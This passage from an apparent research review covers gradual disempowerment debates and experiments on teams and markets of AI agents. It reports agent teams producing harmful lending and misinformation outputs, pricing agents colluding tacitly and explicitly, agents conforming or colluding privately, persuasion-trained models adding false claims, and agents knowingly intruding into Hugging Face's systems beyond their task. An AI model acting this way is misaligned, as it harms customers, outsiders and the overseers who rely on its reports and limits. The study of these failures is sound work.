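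The commenter added that governments might be able to judge their systems' competence only because researchers had already studied how AI systems cooperate and fight. If so, that research would be part of the reason single advisers were trustworthy. Shulman doubted the value of technical work on systems that learn in groups. He expected aligned systems to do that work themselves once they were capable enough, and thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI.

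Some slow harms might be easier for advisers to forecast than for people. The forty procurement directors could not see that everyone was leaving the foundry. But a good adviser might guess this from the fact that similar advisers were looking at the same cheap offer and would probably recommend it. It could warn its director without seeing any other firm's records, though she would still face the coordination gap.

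The advisers could then help design a solution. Kosoy argued that faithful systems that are bad at cooperating could design successors that are good at it. She thought they would have reason to do this if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. In the ten-firm example, a manager could adopt the rule "keep the checks if all nine others have adopted this rule, and otherwise act fast". If each manager could verify what the others had adopted, this would work like a contract that binds nobody until all ten firms have signed.

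Advice can also erode the control it is supposed to protect. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk. Some fraction of the person's behaviour follows its advice, and following the advice increases that fraction over time. Suppose advice governs 10% of a board's behaviour at first, and every quarter the board hands over a tenth of what it still decides for itself. After five years, advice would govern 89% of the board's behaviour.

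In this model, a person's power is what they can guarantee regardless of what the adviser says. The measure of lost power adds how far the adviser has already steered events to how much of this guarantee the person has lost, then subtracts a credit if the adviser is benevolent. A faithful adviser may therefore leave its board better off overall, but the board depends increasingly on the adviser staying faithful. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference to an adviser as neither a problem in itself nor a sure sign of disempowerment.

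### If either remedy would do

Rohin Shah, who summarised both the Production Web and Christiano's factory story for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the two were very similar. In his view, both require AI systems that fail to do what people want and people who fail to coordinate. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that neither story would be very plausible if either failure disappeared or became much less severe.

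This is a significant concession because it means that good enough alignment could prevent the disaster without any special agreement between companies. Critch could consistently accept it because he did not expect companies to align their systems that well. He thought they would try hard to make systems useful to each customer, while hardly anyone worked on relations between the systems. He therefore advised additional researchers to study bargaining and shared governance, but he did not want existing alignment researchers to quit. Shah guessed that technical alignment research was still somewhat more valuable, though he thought researchers' own interests mattered more in choosing what to work on.

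Another reader, who had everyone they mentored study the post, accepted the general idea but thought the story needed businesses to be unrealistically efficient. In the story, much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may revolt. This objection is strongest against the fastest version of the story, in which automated organisations transform the economy within a year. It is less reassuring over several decades, because a protected company can delay automation without stopping its rivals from growing.

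Delay helps only if people use the extra time. One commenter thought Critch's post made the most sense if people could stay safe through constant vigilance, with better institutions and less competitive pressure keeping imperfect systems in check. Christiano meant his factory story to show that such vigilance could work for years and then fail, so he preferred to remove the misalignment itself.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

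Critics repeated much of this argument in 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* endorses the paper's central worry and predicts that people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even if each AI were aligned with its user. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic denied that people could lose all their power this way. The critic argued that shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, so they would ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would take it away, and choose something else if it would. They would do this out of selfishness, without needing to coordinate.

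A defender replied that even today's leaders have less freedom than this assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the needs of the institution they lead and receive money and status in return. The adviser might also answer to the institution. It could tell a citizen that the country was heading towards disempowerment and then decline to help with radical reform, because its government-approved overseers would not allow it. This is a serious objection to relying on advisers that companies and states control, but a weaker one if people have advisers of their own.

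Another reply imagined two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same order but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives the week, A wins, but its people have lost control. The critic answered that B's AI could seek power in the same way as A's and let its people decide how to use the power it gains. If alignment were solved, B would lose almost nothing by doing this and would have a nearly even chance of winning.

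The critic also considered the case where alignment is not solved. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month on safety. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, a 2/6 chance. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's chance of winning with its people in charge is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if safety took no time and were certain to work.

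That is a serious setback, but B suffers it only once. If both teams' resources double every three months, a one-month delay leaves B with about 79% of A's resources, and that ratio then stays the same. If every new system needs another month of work, the ratio falls again each time. The critic suspected that the main disagreement was over whether the delay happens once or recurs.

They also argued about the cost of keeping people alive. The critic estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's present output, and a smaller share as AI enlarged the economy. Somebody replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as today would take nearly all of present output, though less of a larger future output. They added that investors would prefer a company staffed only by AI to one that also paid a person $5,000 a month. The critic accepted that everyone might lose their job, and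 claimed only that some people would stay in control and could cheaply support the rest. The other commenter observed that only one to three people might be in control. The critic's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson likewise guesses that the risks in the paper are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A defender of the thesis answered that its convincing versions require neither, only systems that do what their developers want and approve of. The defender agreed that alignment would solve the problem if "aligned" meant serving the carefully considered wishes of all humanity. The defender also doubted that people could protect themselves by investing in funds that own a little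 of every company, because such funds would struggle to keep up with a radically changing economy.

Critics have also asked how much control people have now. A majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, since laws protect the company too. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the original account assumes today's institutions are aligned with people well enough for corrections to work. If public understanding has already deteriorated, people may be unable to recognise the problem or organise a response. The objection makes the account less precise as a description of decline, but it also weakens the hope that honest warnings would be enough.

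People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules, so handing over a decision does not have to mean losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Both distinctions support the optimists, but a legal right to change the rules does not prove that people could realistically regain their influence. In one version of the Production Web, governments keep their formal authority but cannot shut the companies down without a civil war.

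Jedlička faults the account for leaving out conflict and collective action, and also points out that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption would give people more time, although a war might also give governments a reason to automate faster.

### Where facts could settle the argument

Despite their long exchange in 2021, the two sides agreed on several points. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Shulman thought competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch wanted progress on both alignment and cooperation, and agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. They differed mostly about quantities and what people would do, and evidence could narrow several of those differences.

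- **How quickly do systems drift when people stop checking them?** A company could let an agent run without review for a month, a quarter and a year, then measure how many of its decisions the owners would reverse and how much work it takes to correct the agent. Slow drift and cheap corrections would favour Christiano's view that better alignment removes most of the danger.
- **Does human control cost something once or all the time?** If firms that keep human approval lose a little business at first and then hold their share, Christiano's savings example is a fair guide. If they lose more each year, Critch's early advantage is real.
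- **Can advisers forecast harm that many parties cause together?** A test would have to include losses that build up through thousands of reasonable decisions. Success at predicting a war or a bankruptcy would not be enough.
- **How many parties really decide, and how much of the harm does each one bear?** Shulman's argument works for a few governments that would suffer most of the damage themselves. It is much weaker if thousands of firms can act without their permission, or if each government expects to gain more from speed than it loses.
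- **Would people with formal power act on a warning?** Boards and governments that reverse a profitable decision on their AI's advice would support the optimists, especially if their rivals had not yet done the same.

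## Do well-behaved AI agents stay well behaved when they work together for one owner?

Researchers can't yet experiment on a whole AI economy, but they can compare a team of agents working for one owner with a single agent doing the same job. Critch and Krueger call the team's situation the single/multi case. It should be easier than the case of ten rival firms, because agents that all faithfully serve the same owner have no reason to abandon the plan that is best for that owner.

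Faithful agents working for one owner can still settle on a worse plan. Suppose two agents each choose a file format for a firm's records. The firm gains 10 if both choose the new format, 6 if both choose the old one, and nothing if their choices differ. If each agent expects the other to choose the old format, both will choose it, and the firm earns only 6 even though both agents are perfectly faithful. The owner can solve this with a single instruction, whereas no owner in the ten-firm example could instruct the other nine managers. A team may also go wrong because information gets lost between its members, or because the members were never as faithful as they seemed. Most experiments so far concern these last two problems.

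### A consultancy and a software team

In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Anthropic, published *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams built on the same model.

Ten of the tasks went to an imaginary consultancy, in which AI managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a "communication director" wrote the final proposal. Each task resembled conduct for which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. Its most profitable customers include poorer households and minority communities, who often extend their loans or pay late fees. (Countrywide Financial, the lender behind this example, paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.)

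AI judges scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and again for ethics, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. A low ethics score therefore means that a team was poorly aligned with its developer's rules, though the client might still have been very pleased with the proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coders approved one another's code. For one, the team had to write a program that recommended 50 news articles and got as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation tended to get more views. For the other, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored ethics on these tasks by running the programs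 and counting the misinformation they recommended or the sepsis cases they missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents outscored teams on ethics by an average of 2.92 points. Single agents also refused tasks more often, and refusals scored close to 7 on ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

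People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The AI judges gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of the AI judges. But the human raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how often two raters would have agreed.

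The teams' advantage in business is less convincing. The judges had instructions to mark down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the business score partly measured willingness to do what the client asked. One agent working alone refused the bank's request, offered a plan for responsible lending instead, and scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics with a plan that focused on postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000 and kept records to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

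### How the teams lost sight of the rules

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams behaved worse, and describe two causes. One is the division of labour. When a manager splits a job into parts, each agent thinks about its own part, and any constraint the manager leaves out tends to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that searched the web or projected revenue mostly did not. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, no agent in the software teams kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system.

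In one case, a team of AI agents worked on a program that recommended news articles. One agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that moved the articles most likely to be misinformation to the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both exceeded the 5% limit set in the brief.

The other cause is that objections did not spread. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. The director built its proposal from the contributions of the agents still taking part. Some agents turned their objections into caveats and left the harmful advice in place. In a software team, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method did not mention the conflict when it approved a colleague's plan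 to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make matters worse, because each agent assumes that another is responsible for ethics.

These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from reading transcripts afterward. For example, the researchers did not show that repeating the ethical rules in every subtask would remove the gap, though they did find that adding reviews alone would not.

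Whether the teams did what their owner wanted depended on the task. The bank got more or less the plan it had asked for, which would hurt outsiders, namely its borrowers. The news publisher got a program that broke the publisher's own written limit. A reviewer who saw only the web-search agent's log would have found nothing wrong in either case, but one who checked the director's final proposal or tested the finished program would have seen the problem at once. Because one owner controls all the agents, it can treat the team as a single system and review its output without anyone else's permission.

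### A better model closed most of the gap

The same study supports the hope that better single systems will make better groups. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows the average difference in ethics score between a team and a single agent, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
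| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The teams' business advantage nearly vanished too, falling from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. In the news task, the new model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap did not change. Even there, a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

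The consultancy results also show that testing agents one at a time can miss large differences in how teams of them behave. A single Opus 4.5 agent scored only 0.066 higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent, a difference that was not statistically significant, but a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.50 higher than a team of Opus 4.1 agents.

Averages can also hide rare failures. In two of the consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and the other about an election campaign, teams of Opus 4.5 agents still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

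Results for other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both alone and in teams, so its teams had little room to do worse. GPT-5 mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format, and their teams frequently did worse at business than single agents. Shen and colleagues also graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published rules, in case Anthropic's were an unfair standard. They found that teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, including by 1.4 points in the lending task.

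Teams do not always behave worse than single agents, and training that makes a single agent safer can also make a team safer. But the training made teams safer in only two of the three settings, and an owner could not have told from the single agents' scores which two. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about teams built on the best models of late 2026.

### When the first speaker decides

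Shen and colleagues found that a consultancy's structure mattered little. The gap remained across the 90 versions they sampled, which had 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication. But Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that structure mattered a great deal when agents spoke in turn and the last one made the decision.

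Researchers invented 5,760 credit applications and gave them to four agents acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read what the earlier ones had written. The researchers kept the model and instructions the same across all 24 possible orders. With small models, the share of applications approved ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending only on the order. It was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. With models of about 70 billion parameters, the range was at least 14 percentage points. The paper gives inconsistent figures for these ranges, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

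The larger, more capable models corrected fewer of one another's errors. They agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20%. The approval rate also depended on which agent spoke first, which would not have happened if every agent had judged each application independently. Agreement alone does not prove that the later agents were deferring, because four copies of a good model reading the same application would often agree anyway. Small changes of wording also had large effects. When an early agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers often treated it as a warning, and refusals rose by 23% compared with neutral wording.

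Bajaj and colleagues then had the four agents decide separately and gave their votes to another AI agent acting as judge. Order no longer affected the results, but with a small model the system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. Approval rates for different social groups were almost equal because nearly everyone got a loan. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same arrangement still distinguished between applicants by credit, approving 75% of those with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

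This last result counts against the paper's broad claim that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the size of the model. Size made a large difference when the agents voted separately. The study also doesn't show that any agent was well aligned with the lender beforehand. A lender presumably wants the same application to get the same answer, so a system whose answer changes with the speaking order is failing the lender, and some applicants lose a loan because of it. A reviewer who read one agent's reasoning might well find it sensible, given the earlier agents' responses. She would discover the problem only by running the same applications again with the agents in another order.

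The lender can do that because it decides when each agent speaks. More generally, *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing one rule of interaction at a time, such as what each agent can see or remember, and checking whether the harmful pattern goes away.

### Following the majority

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging arguments. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a typical run, 50 copies of a model each started with one of the two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it a list of the opinions the others held, and asked which of the two it supported.

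They found that one formula fitted nearly all the models and topics. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The model's own leaning is *h*, and *β* is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

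A group can get stuck on the opinion its model does not favour if *β* is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*).

When *β* is 2, the limit is about 0.27. Suppose the model leans slightly towards the first opinion, with *h* = 0.1. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time, but if 90% of the group holds the second opinion, this falls to about 6%. A large group that starts with that 90% majority will keep a majority for the second opinion for a very long time, at about 97% of its members, even though the model leans towards the first. If the leaning were 0.3, which is above the limit, the group would drift back to the first opinion.

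Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, could become trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. On other topics the groups did not become trapped. For example, groups of Gemma agents returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels however they started.

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 of these agents converted a group of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the 35 had left. In some other cases, fewer than one such agent for every ten group members was enough.

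The experiment is better evidence about manipulation than about ordinary teamwork. Groups that started evenly divided moved towards their model's usual opinion, so a group had to be pushed before it would adopt the opposite one. The agents had no task, no memory and no chance to give reasons, and nobody gained or lost from the result. "Aligned" meant only that an agent held the opinion its model favoured, which might not be what any principal wanted. Even so, the experiment shows why testing agents separately can fail to reveal a problem, since an agent from a converted group would give its usual answer if someone questioned it alone.

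### Private conversations

Teams may also split into factions. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared goal, such as allocating software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. They let two of the agents talk on a private channel, without suggesting that the pair should favour themselves. They then measured how far each agent's result fell short of the best it could have got, given what the others did, and checked whether this shortfall was smaller for the pair than for the rest. A separate AI judge read the messages for signs of collusion.

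The pair's relative advantage grew in 11 of the 19 models tested, which is close to what chance would produce. It rose by 0.31 on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. The messages did become more collusive, with the judge's collusion score rising by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but often don't act on the plan.

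Some of the planning looks harmless. In one example message from the uninstructed agents, an agent tells the other which task it is taking and suggests they avoid doing the same work. The researchers also could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. When they told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the pair's advantage grew in 15 of the 19 models, so an explicit instruction had a clearer effect than secrecy did.

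The owner in these experiments wanted the whole group to do well, and pairs of agents that weren't instructed to collude did the group little measurable harm. If a pair had colluded successfully, the owner and the other agents' users would have lost out. A reviewer with either agent's complete log could have read the pair's private messages, and in a further test, auditing the channel significantly reduced collusion.

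### Agents that knew they should stop

Agents may seem better or worse behaved in laboratory tasks than they are in real use, so real incidents matter too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on a message board they had no permission to use. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what happened.

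According to Großmann's account of the findings, agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task but carried on. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were already doing the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents learned from methods the others had posted, and might have failed without those methods.

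Working as a group therefore seems to have given the agents both an excuse for the intrusion and more ability to carry it out. But their principal had not wanted the intrusion, and at least one agent knew this. A good reviewer who read that agent's reasoning in time would have stopped the intrusion without having to understand the group. Although an outside company bore the loss, the case is mainly a failure of individual oversight, not an example of faithful agents causing harm together.

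### Does alignment ever compose?

Großmann bases his claim that alignment does not compose partly on these studies. He reasons that if developers rely on a model's alignment to justify using it, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If developers need to test the group separately, the original guarantee has not carried over. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions, so somebody has to establish alignment again at every level.

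He is right that a team of agents is not guaranteed to pass its tests just because each agent passed its own, as the Opus 4.1 results show. But alignment can still carry over to the team in particular cases, and with Opus 4.5 it very nearly did in two of three settings. The evidence supports his more careful wording, that alignment does not "generally" compose, better than the claim that it never does.

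The four laboratory studies also define alignment in different ways, and Großmann conceded in November 2026 that their agents might not have been perfectly aligned to begin with. Single Opus 4.1 agents that went along with the client's request averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics, which is good but leaves room for flaws that a team could make worse. Anthropic similarly warns, in an overview of its own research on multi-agent systems, that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants. An agent that readily accepts a colleague's judgement may be a pleasant assistant to a careful person, but in a chain of four such agents, an early mistake can pass through uncorrected.

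Whether these flaws are misalignment in each agent or a fault in the group depends partly on how misalignment is defined. For an owner, it matters more whether fixing the agents would be enough. Training them to repeat constraints when they delegate work, and to keep pressing a serious objection, would probably help any team they joined. Changing the speaking order or requiring independent votes would help without retraining, though the credit experiment shows that a new arrangement can cause new faults.

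An owner can test all of these remedies on a complete team before deploying it, and can switch the team off if the remedies fail. Agents with rival owners are harder to test this way, because no single owner can inspect them all or change the rules they follow.

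## What happens when systems with different owners meet in a market?

Small laboratory markets in which AI agents work for rival owners are closer to an AI economy than one firm's team of agents is. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cautions that many of these experiments involve only two agents interacting under fixed rules. Financial markets offer a longer and more realistic record, since programs with rival owners have traded in them for decades.

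### How two sellers keep prices high without agreeing

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If each firm picks its best price given what the other charges, and neither thinks beyond the current period, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price, and each earns a profit of 22.3. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. Customers would then pay 31% more per unit and buy 23% less.

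Two firms that can see each other's prices and expect to keep competing may both keep to the higher price without any contact between them, which economists call tacit collusion. A firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41.2, which is 7.4 more than before. But the other firm will notice, and if it starts a price war that takes both prices down to 1.47, the first firm earns 11.5 less per period than if it had left its price alone. One period of the war is therefore enough to wipe out the gain.

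Simple programs can arrive at it by trial and error, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *p*) for every price *p* it could charge in every situation *s*. In their market, the situation is the set of prices that the firms charged last time. After each period, the program replaces the score of the price it chose with

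(1 − *a*)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + *a*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

*π* is the profit the program has just earned, *δ* is the weight it gives to future profit, *a* sets how fast it learns, and the last term is the best score available in the new situation, *s*′. Because the situation includes the rival's last price, the program can learn that a price cut leads to a situation with low profits. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, although nobody had programmed them to punish each other. Both then returned to high prices over several periods.

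These programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, which made many economists doubt that it would happen in practice. Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues gave each of two firms a pricing agent built on GPT-4 and let the agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or say that the rival was also an AI.

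Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. When the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, profits came close to those of a monopoly. When they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69. The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Few notes mentioned price wars, but in almost all of those that did, the agent wanted to avoid one. When the researchers rewound the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by 0.04 on average. That is a small part of the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of the result.

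In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the problem remained after two years of progress in AI.

The agents' behavior benefited their owners at the customers' expense, as it did when the AI sellers in *Institutional AI* divided up their market. A merchant might have asked her agent beforehand whether it would collude, but GPT-4's response to the researchers was that it would not. She can see the rival's prices in the agent's log, but she has no reason to object on her firm's behalf. Fish and colleagues point out that prices could rise this way even if every merchant acted in good faith.

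A reviewer has more evidence when agents can talk to each other. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". This is ordinary price-fixing, and anyone who read that one agent's messages could have stopped it.

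### When high prices break down

Tacit collusion is easy for two identical sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, made the sellers differ and then added more of them. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
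| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion suffered when sellers were short-sighted, because they cared more about the immediate gain from undercutting than about a later price war. It also suffered when sellers could not see their rivals' past prices, because they could not reliably tell when to retaliate. Differences in ability did not damage collusion in this way, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The pattern has some support outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms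 raised margins only if all local competitors had adopted them.

Two sellers that keep prices high have coordinated without a contract. The managers of the ten firms could in principle protect their human checks in the same way, if they chose repeatedly and could watch one another. A manager that dropped its checks would gain at first, but its owners would end up worse off if the other nine retaliated. However, tacit cooperation almost disappeared with five sellers, so an industry of ten or forty firms could hardly rely on it. In these experiments, agents cooperated most easily in small groups, where sellers can harm customers most.

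*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the instructions that had led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits, and in 29% of runs with the other instructions. Garra then tested three remedies. A warning in each agent's instructions lowered prices but often left them above the competitive level. Making the agents bear the expected cost of damages for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another competitor had the strongest effect. The warning is a form of individual oversight, while the other two remedies change sellers' incentives.

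Whether agents keep prices high depends on their set-up as well as their instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which every customer buys from the cheaper seller. Theory predicts prices close to cost there, and most standard learning programs reached that level, although some took millions of periods. Language-model agents kept prices high when they read the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. When both agents instead received only a summary and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 periods, they competed prices down.

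In some markets, agents of different designs settled into a cycle in which one held a high price, the other learned to sell just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model will miss part of what influences the price. Their results also imply that even a complete audit of one seller could miss this influence, since the same agent may compete hard against one rival and settle into high prices with another.

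Firms are starting to use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. None of the experiments measures what has happened to prices at these companies, which face changing costs, customers who shop around and rivals that sell different products.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Firms compete through what they tell people as well as prices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to persuade simulated audiences. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

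The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

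The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different versions of the training. The table below instead shows each model's gain alongside its own change in false claims, using only the second version. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
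|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. They nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, the largest change, but Llama's posts became more accurate. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose by about a tenth. El and Zou then repeated the work with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by life story. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average. The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

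Someone reviewing a single model could have found the false claims. El and Zou found them by giving GPT-4o each message together with its source, and any firm could do the same with its own model. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. The trend is harder to notice than the individual falsehoods. Llama made false claims in roughly 23 of about 1,000 sales pitches before the training and roughly 27 afterwards. A manager who read 50 pitches from before the training and 50 from after it would probably find one false claim each time.

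Since the models broke an explicit instruction, this is mainly a failure of individual oversight. Competition matters because it affects whether the owner wants to correct the failure. A more truthful model may sell less, and most of the harm from the falsehoods falls on buyers, voters and readers. But the experiment doesn't test this part of the argument, because no firm in it loses customers to a less scrupulous rival and then lowers its own standards. Developers can also set limits that their customers cannot remove. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material, although they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

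### A restaurant market and a town

Larger simulations have had more mixed results, some of them encouraging. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. In the larger version, the agents of 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, asked the businesses' agents questions, received offers and paid. A customer benefited only if the purchase met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and benefited more if the price was low.

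When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum possible total benefit for customers. With an ordinary search tool, the leading models still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but not which restaurants had the right amenities. Several models also resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to choose a particular restaurant.

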